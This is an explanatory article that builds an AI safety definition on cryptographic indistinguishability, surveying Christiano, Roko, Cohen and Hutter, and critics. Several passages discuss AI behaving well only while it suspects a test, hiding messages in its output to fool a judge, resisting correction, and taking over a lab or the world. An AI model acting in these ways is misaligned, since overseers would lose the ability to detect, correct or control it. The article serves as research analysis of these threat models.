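# Indistinguishability from human behavior as a definition of safe AI

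## How does cryptography define security by indistinguishability?

Indistinguishability from human behavior is a proposed standard for judging whether an AI system is safe. A system meets the standard if no efficient test can tell its behavior from that of a human doing the same work. "Safe" is very hard to define, while "behaves as this careful person would" at least refers to someone who exists. The standard takes its form from cryptography. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have called a real system secure if nobody with realistic computing power can tell it from an imaginary system that is obviously secure. How that comparison works determines most of what the AI standard can guarantee and most of what it leaves open.

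### Distinguishers and advantage

The definition starts with two sources of data, X and Y. Someone flips a fair coin and draws a sample from X on heads or from Y on tails. A distinguisher is a procedure that reads the sample, without seeing the coin, and outputs 1 for "this came from X" or 0 for "this came from Y". In the AI case, X would be the AI system, Y the human, and the sample a transcript, meaning the record of inputs and outputs that a test may see.

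The advantage of a distinguisher D is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on each source:

advantage(D) = |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

A distinguisher that ignores the sample has advantage 0, and one that never errs has advantage 1. Suppose D outputs 1 on 60% of samples from X and on 50% of samples from Y, so that its advantage ε is 0.1. It guesses correctly if the sample came from X and it outputs 1, or if the sample came from Y and it outputs 0. That happens with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55. Writing p and q for the two rates, with p the larger, the general sum is

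½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2 = ½ + ε/2

So an advantage of ε buys only ε/2 in correct guesses above chance. (Some authors measure advantage from ½ instead. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, does so for encryption, and his figure for the same guesser is half as large.)

Cryptographers want the advantage to be tiny for every distinguisher that an attacker could feasibly run. They usually make this precise with a security parameter λ, a number that sets things like key length. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher that runs in time polynomial in λ has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every polynomial p the advantage falls below 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. For example, 2^−λ is negligible but 1/λ^100 is not. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, points out that a single negligible function has to cover all inputs. If each input could have its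 own, a scheme could meet the definition even if it failed completely on every input until λ was enormous relative to that input.

Asymptotic definitions of indistinguishability let the security parameter λ go to infinity, so they don't apply to a system of one fixed size. The definition for such a system instead requires every distinguisher within a stated computing budget to have advantage at most a stated ε.

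### A generator that only looks random

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a longer string, say 256 bits, that passes for random. Its output is far from uniformly random, because there are 2^256 strings of that length and the generator can produce at most 2^128 of them. A distinguisher with unlimited computation could list every string the generator can produce and output "generator" whenever the sample is on the list. A truly random string is on the list with probability at most 2^−128, so this distinguisher's advantage is at least 1 − 2^−128. But the method is impractical, since a machine that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 10^19 years to finish the list. The generator is good if no efficient distinguisher does much better than guessing.

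Statistical indistinguishability places no limit on the distinguisher's computation. It requires the total variation distance between two sources to be tiny. This distance is half the sum, over all possible samples, of the absolute difference between their two probabilities, and it equals the largest advantage any distinguisher could have. Two statistically close sources are also computationally indistinguishable, but the converse is false. The output of a good pseudorandom generator can have a distance of almost 1, the maximum, from true randomness, even though no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

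Encryption shows why cryptographers settle for the weaker notion. The one-time pad takes a random key as long as the message and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The ciphertexts have exactly the same distribution whatever the message, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing from them. But Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many keys as messages. The National University of Singapore's lecture notes *Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (2026) give a short proof. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to at most one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some message could not have produced that ciphertext, and the eavesdropper can rule that message out. Encrypting a gigabyte with perfect secrecy therefore requires a gigabyte of key. With a pseudorandom generator, two people can instead share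 128 bits and stretch them to the length of the message.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would settle the open problem of whether P differs from NP. Cryptographers instead prove that a good distinguisher against a particular generator would yield a fast algorithm for a problem that people have long tried and failed to solve quickly, such as factoring large numbers. The generator's security then rests on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. They need this kind of argument because the definition covers every efficient test. The lecture notes *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* list some tests that a generator's output must pass, such as having roughly as many 01s as 10s, but a bad generator can pass any such list and fail a test that isn't on it.

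### Events that a distinguisher can check

So far the definition concerns only a guessing game, but a proof of a few lines shows why it matters outside the game.

Suppose every allowed distinguisher has advantage at most ε between X and Y. Let E be an event, and suppose an allowed procedure C reads the sample and outputs 1 exactly when E has occurred. Then C is itself an allowed distinguisher, and its advantage is the difference between the probability of E under X and under Y. That difference is therefore at most ε.

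If an event E never happens in the ideal source, it happens with probability at most ε in the real one. This holds for any E that can be checked within the budget, even if nobody thought of E in advance. If the check C errs with probability up to δ on each source, the bound loosens to ε + 2δ. The same reasoning covers anything an efficient process computes from the sample, as long as the process and the check together stay within the budget. This is why Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, can call pseudorandom numbers as good as random for any downstream task. An argument that similar AI behavior yields similar outcomes would have to use the same step.

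The proof works only if a procedure within the budget can decide from the sample whether E occurred. Without such a procedure, it gives no bound. The bound is also additive. With ε = 0.01, an event with a one-in-a-million chance in the ideal source could have a chance of about one in a hundred in the real one, ten thousand times as high, and the two sources would still be ε-indistinguishable.

Indistinguishability keeps the probability of any easily checked event nearly the same, but averages can still differ widely. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from game theory with two payoffs that are both 0 except with probability ε, when one is +1 and the other is −1. No distinguisher has an advantage above ε, yet one average is positive and the other negative. The averages differ by only 2ε, but if ε is one in a million and the rare payoffs are scaled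 up to plus and minus a million, the averages become +1 and −1. The difference is limited to about Bε only if the payoff is easy to compute and always lies in a range of width B.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first rigorous definition of secure encryption in 1984. They stated it in two equivalent ways, one of which is a game. The attacker names two messages, a challenger picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker is right noticeably more than half the time. Because the attacker chooses the messages, the definition covers an eavesdropper who already knows that the text is one of two possibilities.

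The proof above also applies to encryption with a pad that comes from a generator. If the pad were truly random, the ciphertext would carry no information about the message, and the attacker would guess right exactly half the time. An efficient procedure can check whether the attacker guesses right: it takes a string that is either random or from the generator, uses it as the pad, runs the attacker, and outputs 1 if the guess is correct. The attacker's success rate with the generator's pad is therefore at most ½ + ε. Shoup proves the security of ElGamal, a public-key scheme, with a distinguisher built in this way.

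### Many replacements

Real systems use their components over and over, so one has to know how the error adds up. Let H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ be a chain of distributions that starts at the real system and ends at the ideal one, where each link replaces a single real component with its ideal version. Suppose that no allowed distinguisher has advantage above ε between neighbors. For any D, write pᵢ for the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. Then

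p₀ − pₙ = (p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ)

and since each bracket is at most ε in size, the total is at most nε. Cryptographers call this the hybrid argument, after the half-real, half-ideal distributions in the middle of the chain.

The standard example of a hybrid argument turns a generator that adds one bit into a generator that adds as many as you like. The new generator runs the original one, outputs one bit, uses the rest as the next seed, and repeats this n times. In the hybrid Hᵢ, the first i output bits are true coin flips and the rest come from the generator, so H₀ is the generator's full output and Hₙ is entirely random. Consecutive hybrids differ in one call to the original generator. Anyone who could tell the full output from random with advantage δ could therefore attack a single call with advantage δ/n, by choosing the call's position at random. The attacker has to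 produce the rest of the string itself, and that work counts toward its computing limit.

When ε is negligible and n is polynomial, nε is also negligible, so cryptographers rarely worry about it. With fixed numbers, nε can be large enough to matter. For a million replacements at ε = 10⁻⁹, the bound is one in a thousand. At ε = 10⁻⁴, it reaches 1 after ten thousand replacements and so no longer limits the probability.

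### Simulators and ideal worlds

Goldwasser and Micali's other definition of secure encryption, semantic security, tries to capture directly the idea that an attacker learns nothing from a ciphertext. The definition has to allow for what the attacker may already know, such as that the message is in English or is one of two names. They therefore compare two attackers. One receives the ciphertext and any side information. The other receives the same side information and the length of the message, but no ciphertext. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker of the first kind, some attacker of the second kind can guess any fact about the message almost as well.

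Lindell explains how to construct such a second attacker. It generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros, runs the first attacker on the result, and copies its answer. If the first attacker did noticeably worse on this ciphertext than on the real one, it could be used to tell encryptions apart, which the scheme's security rules out. Cryptographers call a procedure like this a simulator. Without the secret, it produces something that looks like what the attacker would have seen.

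Zero-knowledge proofs depend entirely on simulators. In these proofs, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without conveying anything else. Suppose the prover knows how to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match, which is hard to work out in general. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colors at random and puts each point's color in a sealed envelope. The verifier picks one link, the prover opens the envelopes for its two points, and the verifier checks that the colors differ. If no valid coloring exists, at least one link must fail this check, so in a network with m links the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m per round. After m × n rounds, where n is the number of points, the chance that a cheating prover is never caught is below e^−n.

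Intuitively, the verifier learns only that the statement is true, because each round shows it just two different random colors. To prove this, cryptographers use a simulator that doesn't know a coloring. The simulator guesses which link the verifier will pick, puts two different random colors at the ends of that link, and fills the other envelopes with zeros. If the verifier picks another link, the simulator rewinds the verifier to the start of the round, much like restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine, and tries again. It guesses correctly after about m tries on average, where m is the number of links, and the resulting record looks just like the record of a real proof. The verifier could therefore have produced alone whatever it could extract from talking to the prover. A cheating prover can't use the same trick because it can't rewind the verifier.

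The simulated record and the real one are identical if the envelopes are ideal. Replacing the envelopes with actual cryptographic commitments makes the records only computationally indistinguishable, because a verifier who could break the commitments would see the zeros in the simulated record.

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, extended the comparison to practically any cryptographic task, following an approach that he traces to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. He compares a real protocol with an ideal functionality. The parties run the real protocol in the presence of an adversary who may control the network and corrupt some of them. The ideal functionality is an imagined trusted party that takes everyone's inputs in private, computes the results and hands them out. For a sealed-bid auction, it would collect the bids, announce the winner and the price, and reveal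 nothing else. In the ideal world, a simulator takes the adversary's place.

The environment is an additional program that represents everything outside the protocol, including human users and other protocols. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs, exchanges messages with the adversary (or the simulator) throughout, and finally outputs one bit. The protocol realizes the functionality if for every adversary there is a simulator such that, for every environment, the probability that the environment outputs 1 differs between the two worlds by at most a negligible amount. The simulator can depend on the adversary, but the same simulator must work against all environments.

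The environment is a distinguisher that interacts with the protocol while it runs. In an earlier definition that Canetti restates, the environment could act only before and after the run, and some natural protocols that satisfied this definition became insecure when two copies ran at the same time under a coordinated attack. Canetti's stricter definition rules out rewinding the environment, which makes simulators harder to build, but it supports a composition theorem. If a protocol meets the definition for an ideal functionality, it can replace every call to that functionality in any larger protocol, and no environment can tell the difference.

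These definitions depend on the ideal world being secure, which the formalism does not prove. People accept that it is secure because they can read its description and see what an attacker could do. An attacker who receives no ciphertext, for example, clearly learns nothing from it. A trusted party is also easy to inspect because it is a short program. Canetti sketches one for a message channel with two rules: when the sender submits a message, the trusted party records it and shows it to the adversary, and when the adversary names a recorded message, the trusted party delivers it. Anyone can see from these rules that the adversary reads every message and may delay, drop or repeat messages, but cannot forge one. Readers can also judge whether this channel suits their purpose.

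A protocol inherits its ideal's weaknesses as well as its strengths. In *PRETTINESS*, Vakarjuk and Pankova (2026) design a service that stores driving licences and similar credentials in encrypted form, and they prove it secure in Canetti's framework. Their requirements let the service see which institution issues a credential and which kinds of attribute the user asks for, but not the values. They chose not to require that a verifier be unable to connect two showings of the same credential, because the verifier in the legal transactions they have in mind is meant to know who the user is. The proof therefore does not guarantee anonymity.

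## How would the definition be stated for an AI system?

In the AI version of the cryptographic definition, an AI system replaces the real protocol and a person replaces the trusted party. The AI system is the imitator, M, and the person is the reference human, H. An environment, Z, supplies the inputs. It might simulate a customer with a complaint or a software project with a bug in it. In each round, Z sends an input, M or H responds, and Z chooses its next input based on the response. Z(M) is the transcript of the whole exchange when the imitator responds, and Z(H) is the transcript when the human does. Both are random, since people and AI systems may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

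M is then (t, ε)-indistinguishable from H over a class of environments if, for every Z in the class and every distinguisher D that runs in at most t steps,

|Pr[D(Z(M)) = 1] − Pr[D(Z(H)) = 1]| ≤ ε

where an output of 1 means "AI". In Canetti's framework a single program both questions the parties and guesses. Here the two jobs are separate, so the definer can limit them separately. The inputs might be only those that real customers would send, for example, while the judge has a data center.

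The formula has no definite meaning until someone specifies who H is, what H sees, what the transcript includes, how large t and ε are, how many transcripts D gets, and which environments are in the class.

### The human and the human's situation

H could be one person, a group, or a random member of a population, and the choice affects what M has to do to imitate it. Suppose half of a population always writes "colour" and the other half always writes "color", and M flips a coin each time the word comes up. If the word occurs once in a transcript, M matches a random member of the population exactly. If it occurs ten times, every human transcript uses one spelling throughout, but M's does so with probability only 2 × 2^−10, or about 0.2%. A distinguisher that outputs "AI" whenever it sees both spellings then has an advantage of about 0.998. To imitate a population over a long transcript, M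 has to act like one member of it throughout.

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen proposes using a group of people as the standard for human behavior. He would put them in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other files, and record what they type. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that happens between keystrokes is input. He adds that these can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions, so the definition also includes who is recruited.

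In *Against mimicry*, an article on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano interprets a person "in the AI's situation" as someone who operates the AI's body or interface by remote control. The person pursues their own interests as usual, but their outputs have exactly the same format as the AI's. Because a person may be bad at this (few people can steer a robot arm well by hand), Christiano suggests that the AI could be compared to a person helped by a simpler AI that handles the basic motions. The standard of comparison would then include any flaws in the helper.

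The person at the controls also sees things that the AI doesn't. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a problem, because the imitator can predict the person's behavior from whatever sensor readings it has. Such predictions can reproduce the distribution of transcripts without reproducing how the person's actions depend on what they see. Suppose someone steers a warehouse robot while looking through a window, and the robot's sensors can't detect water. The floor is wet on 10% of trips, and the person detours on those trips. An imitator that detours on a random 10% of trips produces exactly the right distribution of transcripts, but it drives across a wet floor on 9% of all trips, which the person never does. If the transcript included a photograph of the floor, a distinguisher could look for wet floors without detours and would have an advantage of 0.09.

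Memory causes a similar difficulty. Christiano (2016), in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, imagines an AI that hands each task to a human with probability 1% and otherwise does what it predicts the human would do. But a person who steps in for one task in a hundred hasn't done the other ninety-nine. Discussing a related scheme, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) objected that people may behave differently when they aren't familiar with the last 99 questions that the simulation has them answering. Whoever states the definition has to choose between a human who does the whole sequence, which is expensive, and one who reads a log of it and continues from there. These two reference humans may well behave differently.

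### What the transcript records

Only what is in the transcript can count against the imitator, and Cohen's plan relies on this. He wants to use imitators because they could think much faster than people and there could be very many of them, and he hopes that enough of them could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. A distinguisher that could see timing would spot an imitator that types a page a second, so the transcript has to leave out time. It also has to leave out the number of copies at work. The comparison therefore doesn't cover what a thousand fast copies do together, even if each of them types exactly what a person would have typed.

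A fuller transcript is harder to imitate, because the imitator must also match details that have nothing to do with safety. One reader of Cohen's post objected that a predictor of human keystrokes has to model people's error tendencies, their biases and the memories that a picture sets off, whereas an AI that pursues a goal can ignore most of this. The reader worried that a dangerous AI might therefore come sooner than an accurate imitator. Cohen replied that the predictor only has to model people in the situations they will actually be in, which is another reason the class of environments matters.

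The definition can also cover more than ordinary behavior. For a simulated brain, Christiano suggested having the model output intermediate results, or simulate measurements that someone might take of the brain, and giving these to the distinguisher as well. He doubted that this would help much.

### Budget, samples and environments

The budget t limits the steps D takes to run, not the work of finding D. The definition therefore includes judges that nobody has built or knows how to build. If t is large enough to run the imitator, one of these judges contains a copy of it and computes how likely the imitator was to produce the transcript. Nobody can do the same for the human, because nobody has a formula for how likely a person is to produce a given transcript.

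The definition has to state how many transcripts the distinguisher sees, because the number matters about as much as the budget. The earlier distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1 outputs "AI" on 60% of one source's samples and 50% of the other's. If it instead sees 100 independent transcripts from the same source and answers "AI" when it would have labeled more than 55 of them "AI", its advantage rises to about 0.7. With 1,000 transcripts and a cutoff of 550, its advantage is above 0.99. A value of ε that looks small for one conversation can therefore allow near-certain detection over a month of conversations.

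Errors also build up within a single long transcript. An imitator that responds 10,000 times a day produces about 3.65 million responses a year. The hybrid argument guarantees ε = 0.01 for the whole year only if the advantage on each response, whatever came before it, is at most about 3 × 10^−9. Mitropolsky, who defines intelligence by a game in which AI agents try to pass for one another, writes that he doesn't know the right ε and that it may have to depend on the number of rounds.

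The main decision about the class of environments is whether the bound should hold on average or in the worst case. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a phrase that makes M do something H would never do. If the environment picks a conversation at random, a distinguisher that looks for this behavior has an advantage of 0.001. If the class includes an environment that always uses the phrase, the advantage is 1. The formula above covers the worst case because it applies to every Z, but it becomes an average if the class contains only one environment, which draws its conversations from everyday use. Worst-case bounds are far more useful for safety but much harder to support with evidence, since H has never met most of the situations in a large class.

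### Two published versions

Christiano proposed a version of the definition in April 2016, in the discussion under Arbital's *Faithful simulation*. The article is about an AI tasked with simulating a person's brain faster than the brain itself runs. The simulation must avoid errors such as a slight mistake in the model of serotonin that turns the simulated person into a psychopath. It can't copy the brain exactly, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to different behavior later. Checking each neuron separately isn't enough either, because errors no larger than thermal noise could still change the person as a whole if they all pointed in the same direction.

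Christiano proposed that an adequate model should be hard to distinguish from the original brain "based on input/output behavior alone". Chaos is then not a problem, because the model only has to produce the same distribution of behavior, and two runs of the same brain would also differ from each other. To specify how hard the distinction should be, he wanted an "equally competent" modeler and distinguisher, with the modeler trying to fool the distinguisher. He also wanted the distinguisher to be able to learn to detect the differences that matter.

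The other version comes from Roko, a writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*. His "strong form" of the Turing test assumes that for any human there exists a machine that no detector can statistically tell from that human by their outputs. The detector may combine machines and people, using up to 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) in total, which would take a supercomputer doing 10^18 a second about 30,000 years. Another published copy of the essay allows 10^35.

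| | Christiano's standard | Roko's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The system to be modeled, such as a person's brain | Any one human, as an ensemble of copies |
| Transcript | Inputs and outputs, perhaps with intermediate results | Information outputs |
| Distinguisher | As competent as the modeler | Any mix of machines and people up to 10^30 operations |
| Environments | Not specified | About a year of life, from ordinary starting conditions |
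| ε | No number | No number |

As AI improves, Christiano's judge improves along with the imitator, while Roko's has a fixed budget. Mitropolsky proposes a judge of the same type as the agent being imitated. If that agent is human, the judges are human too, as in Turing's original game, and a strongly superhuman imitator would outclass them.

The choice between Roko's two limits also matters for the argument he builds on the test, in which the detector is everyone whom an AI hasn't yet replaced, together with the rest of the world. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, eight billion people perform about 2.5 × 10^32 operations in a year. This is over the smaller limit and well under the larger one.

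Roko's test compares the human and the machine over a year, starting from "run-of-the-mill" conditions such as being sleepy, slightly tipsy or distracted. In the comments, a reader objected that a clever AI could act human while it suspects a test and pursue its own goals afterwards. Roko answered that such an AI has failed, because it must act as the human would in all circumstances, including when nobody is looking. That is a worst-case standard, which the original wording doesn't include. He also insisted that nobody carries out the strong form of the test, comparing it to a building's center of mass, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it. This is a fair defense of a definition, but it means that Roko's test can't be used to find out whether a particular AI is safe to use.

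Yudkowsky (2016) gave a more technical reply to Christiano's standard, calling the approach promising but listing ways it could fail. The AI might satisfy "no differences you know about" by avoiding learning about inconvenient ones. A limited AI might test small pieces of the simulated brain and miss a cumulative error that makes schizophrenia 80% likely. He also thought an equally smart adversary might always be able to tell the copy from the original, particularly if the copy runs fast enough to be useful. Every copy would then fail, so the standard could not separate good copies from bad ones.

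Christiano agreed that this last problem was a big one, but only for some tasks. An imitator that outputs a single bit only has to get one probability right, while a long output gives it many more ways to make a mistake. He also had the opposite worry, that even an equally smart judge may miss a bad copy, such as one that hides messages in its output.

### Samples in place of a specification

Cryptography's trusted party follows rules that anyone can read, but for H there is only a name, a record and some samples of behavior. Under Christiano's 1% scheme, 100,000 tasks would yield about 1,000 human samples. If H does something terrible on one task in 10,000, those samples have about a 10% chance of including it. The imitator could meet the definition and still do the terrible thing, and probably nobody would have seen H do it. A reader of Cohen's post raised this concern about extreme or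 unusual circumstances, in which people, and therefore faithful imitations of them, may not be safe.

Cryptography also has a security parameter that designers can adjust, and AI imitation has no equivalent. If 128-bit keys look too short, a designer can move to 256 bits. Honest users then do slightly more computation, while an attacker who tries every key needs 2^128 times as many attempts. More training data or a larger model may well reduce an imitator's ε, but no theorem gives the rate, and if the imitator's developers have more computing power, the judges may too. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano expects that most realistic systems won't be able to mimic human performance exactly in any rich domain, and he doubts that they will meet any quantitative approximation to it. For a given AI system, ε is a fixed number that somebody has to estimate, and it may not be small.

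An imitator trained on human samples also lacks the kind of proof that backs a pseudorandom generator. Nobody has shown that telling a language model from a person is as hard as factoring.

### A reference or a written predicate

Given these weaknesses, it might seem better to write down what safe behavior is and to prove things about that. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) set out a definition of this kind in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. It rests on a predicate φ, a rule that takes a prompt, its context and the AI's result and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Two games follow from it:

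- In the completeness game, nobody interferes with the system. An efficient procedure that hasn't seen the model picks a prompt and a context, and the system is p-complete if φ accepts the result with probability at least p, whatever the procedure.
- In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt. Depending on the version of the game, it may also see the finished model, query it, tamper with the training data or insert text into the context. It wins if φ rejects the result. A second predicate excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

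The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that the completeness game already allows. The system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, for example, an efficient adversary can force an unacceptable result at most 3% of the time.

The security game contains no human, so a result that φ rejects counts against the system even if every person would have given it. Under a human reference, such a result counts only to the extent that the imitator gives it more often than H does. The predicate φ can also be the conjunction of a rule for helpfulness and a rule for harmlessness. Villa and colleagues use this to build a system from one AI that proposes results and another that checks them. But φ is applied to one result at a time, so it can't detect a fault in how often a result occurs. Suppose an assistant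 recommends the same one of two equally good suppliers to every customer, where people would have split about evenly. φ would accept each recommendation, but a distinguisher with a few dozen transcripts would detect the pattern.

Villa and colleagues treat φ as given, though they state that it isn't implementable. Users, developers and regulators may disagree about what it should accept. It also has to cover a broad notion of harmlessness, which includes not telling a student that 13 + 27 = 3.14. Goldwasser ran into the same difficulty when she hoped to use cryptographic tools to stop models from producing bad information, and then had to say what "bad" meant. She told the reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the usual definition of alignment refers to human values, which "seem to be a moving target".

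A human reference saves the definer from writing φ. Let φ be any rule that a distinguisher can check on the transcript within its budget. By the argument about checkable events in the previous section,

Pr[M breaks φ] ≤ Pr[H breaks φ] + ε

If H gives an unacceptable result 0.5% of the time and ε is 0.01, the imitator does so at most 1.5% of the time. This bound, H's rate plus ε, holds for every checkable rule at once, including rules for unusual cases that a drafting committee would have missed. It also covers trade-offs between rules, because H has already made them. But Villa and colleagues' φ may not be checkable within the budget, in which case the bound doesn't apply to it.

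The definer still has to choose a person, and that choice decides much of what φ would have decided. The standard also depends on when the behavior is sampled. Cohen would freeze the imitator once its makers are satisfied with it, which fixes the standard at the judgment the imitated people had that year. If the makers keep collecting samples and retraining, the standard changes as those people do, for better or worse.

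## Would an AI that meets the definition be safe and useful?

Limiting an AI's rate of harm to H's rate plus ε is reassuring only if H rarely does the harmful thing. Michael Cohen, who had earlier proposed imitating a house of people at a computer, and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that for the worst harm, H's rate is about as low as it could be. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control of everyone and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from any human.

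Anyone who wants to build such an AI also has to believe that training will bring a system close to indistinguishability. Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer concern a goal-seeking subroutine that takes control of the imitator. They reply that the subroutine would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world, and that training would tend to gradually remove it. David Krueger raised a different objection in 2019. He argued that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that favors simple explanations might adopt the optimal version, which for almost any X starts with seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned like that in any context, so all the data count against it. This seems right for a finished imitator but is less clear for one partway through training,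 which might learn to plan before it learns how lazily and narrowly people plan.

The argument extends to harms short of extinction. Suppose H is corrigible, meaning that H lets other people correct or stop H. If M weren't corrigible, it would sooner or later act differently from H, and a distinguisher could use the difference. For example, suppose H works at an AI lab and could take it over by force, but never does so in any sample. Even a simple distinguisher could guess that H wouldn't do so now, so M would fail the test if it tried to take over the lab.

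A subtle plot, such as a small change to the lab's software, is harder to catch. Reading the imitator's internal states could help the distinguisher if noticing a harmful plan is no harder than inventing it, but the definition compares two transcripts, and H has no internal states of the same kind. A distinguisher that saw a neural network's activations on only one side would know at once which was the AI, so every imitator would fail. Internal access may well still help a human inspector.

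### Power that nobody has had

When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the title but found the argument weak. He argued that nobody has ever been able to gain total control over humanity, so the fact that no one has done it isn't evidence that people would decline the chance. He wrote that we have "zero data" on what someone would do with such power, and he thought some people would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else.

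Grilo answered that people's wants have limits. Someone who received $10 million would have little desire to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and a good imitator would be the same. People also usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would not be acting like a human. There would probably be many imitators, which would keep each other in check. A person would also have reason not to cause human extinction, since it would kill their own family and friends and leave nobody to praise them.

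Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks. But he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, provided they could get it and spend it. He was also "pretty confident" that most people wouldn't want extinction, but he stressed that this is an extrapolation and that thousands of years of history don't directly support it.

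Barnett's objection removes most of the support for Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator wouldn't take control. It does much less to weaken their claim that an imitator in control wouldn't let everyone die, which rests on what we know of people's attachments. So the claim that an imitator is "existentially safe" may hold if it refers only to extinction. A permanent dictatorship without extinction would still be a catastrophe, and there is much less evidence that an imitator wouldn't establish one.

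Grilo's point about many imitators also depends on whom they imitate. Suppose 10% of people would seize total power if they could. If 50 imitators of different, randomly chosen people each got a separate chance, the probability that at least one would take it is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If all 50 imitated the same person, the probability would be nearer 10%, but all 50 might well try it together, and none would be a check on the others.

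Barnett himself thinks imitators are probably safe, because he doubts that imitation will give them godlike powers. Part of Cohen and Hutter's case also relies on the imitator's limited abilities. They consider an imitator deliberately set up to continue a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. They argue that the human author it imitates could describe the takeover of a fictional world but couldn't write a plan that works in the real one. This is a good argument, but it depends on the author's ignorance rather than the author's kindness. Barnett warns that relying on a system's weakness is an unsound strategy in the long run.

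Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, called the whole argument naive because some people, such as violent religious extremists, want mass death. An AI indistinguishable from such a person would meet the definition. Grilo replied that extremists won't train the most powerful models, and cited a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini. That may be true, but the protection would then come from the cost of training, not from the definition. Imitating the general population doesn't remove the problem either. If one person in a million would end the world given the means, a perfect imitator of a random person would act as such a person in about ten of every ten million independent sessions.

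### "No worse than a person" and "safe"

Well-meaning people may become unsafe when their circumstances change enough. Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) compares human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data or inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such failures. An AI that does what people want could still give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development can't keep up.

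Dai worries about what happens to the people AI serves, but the concern applies at least as much to the people AI imitates. An imitator may work at a hundred times human speed, alongside thousands of copies of itself, with authority over things the original person never controlled. No one's character has been tested under those conditions. If the person would have gone wrong there, a faithful imitator will too, and it should still meet the definition because no distinguisher should be able to tell its behavior from the person's.

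Whoever writes the definition can try to avoid this by choosing H's circumstances, since people in comfortable surroundings probably behave better than people under extreme pressure. But the bound applies only to environments in the class, so it guarantees nothing about an imitator of comfortable people at a computer once somebody puts it in charge of an army. One could instead ask the comfortable people what they would do with an army and imitate their answers. This brings the army into the class, but people who only imagine a crisis may judge it less well than people in the middle of it.

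*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) uses the term "behavioral alignment" for a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a human. Value alignment is then a special case, because moral behavior is only part of human behavior. A machine that matches all human behavior would also behave immorally as often as people do, so meeting the definition does not by itself make it safe.

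Society tolerates that part in people because each person's reach is small. Suppose a careful official makes a disastrous decision once in 10,000 and takes 20 decisions a day. That is one disaster every 500 working days, and colleagues, courts and journalists have time to respond. A thousand copies of the official, each working a hundred times as fast, take two million decisions a day and make 200 disastrous ones. Every copy is exactly as safe as the official, and ε is zero. What has changed is the number of decisions. (Rare harms below ε add to this total, and a later section deals with them.)

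An AI that is no worse than a person would still be worth having. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible at earning a reward. They think a sufficiently competent reinforcement learning agent that plans over the long term would plausibly make human extinction likely, and they want regulators to restrict such agents without burdening imitators. This advice doesn't exempt today's leading language models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that these models are reinforcement learning agents that a training penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model.

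### The same bound limits ability

The proof about checkable events also applies to good events. Let E be "the answer is correct", for a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers an efficient procedure can check. If H solves 5% of them and ε is 0.01, an indistinguishable imitator solves between 4% and 6%. A system that solved 95% would fail the definition, because a distinguisher that outputs "AI" on every correct answer would have an advantage of 0.9. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for more than two decades, so a strong one fails the definition on its moves alone, even if it is harmless.

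The same inequality therefore limits both harm and ability. Making ε smaller or widening the class of tests tightens both limits. So the economic value of a perfect imitator comes almost entirely from what the transcript leaves out, such as its speed and the number of copies.

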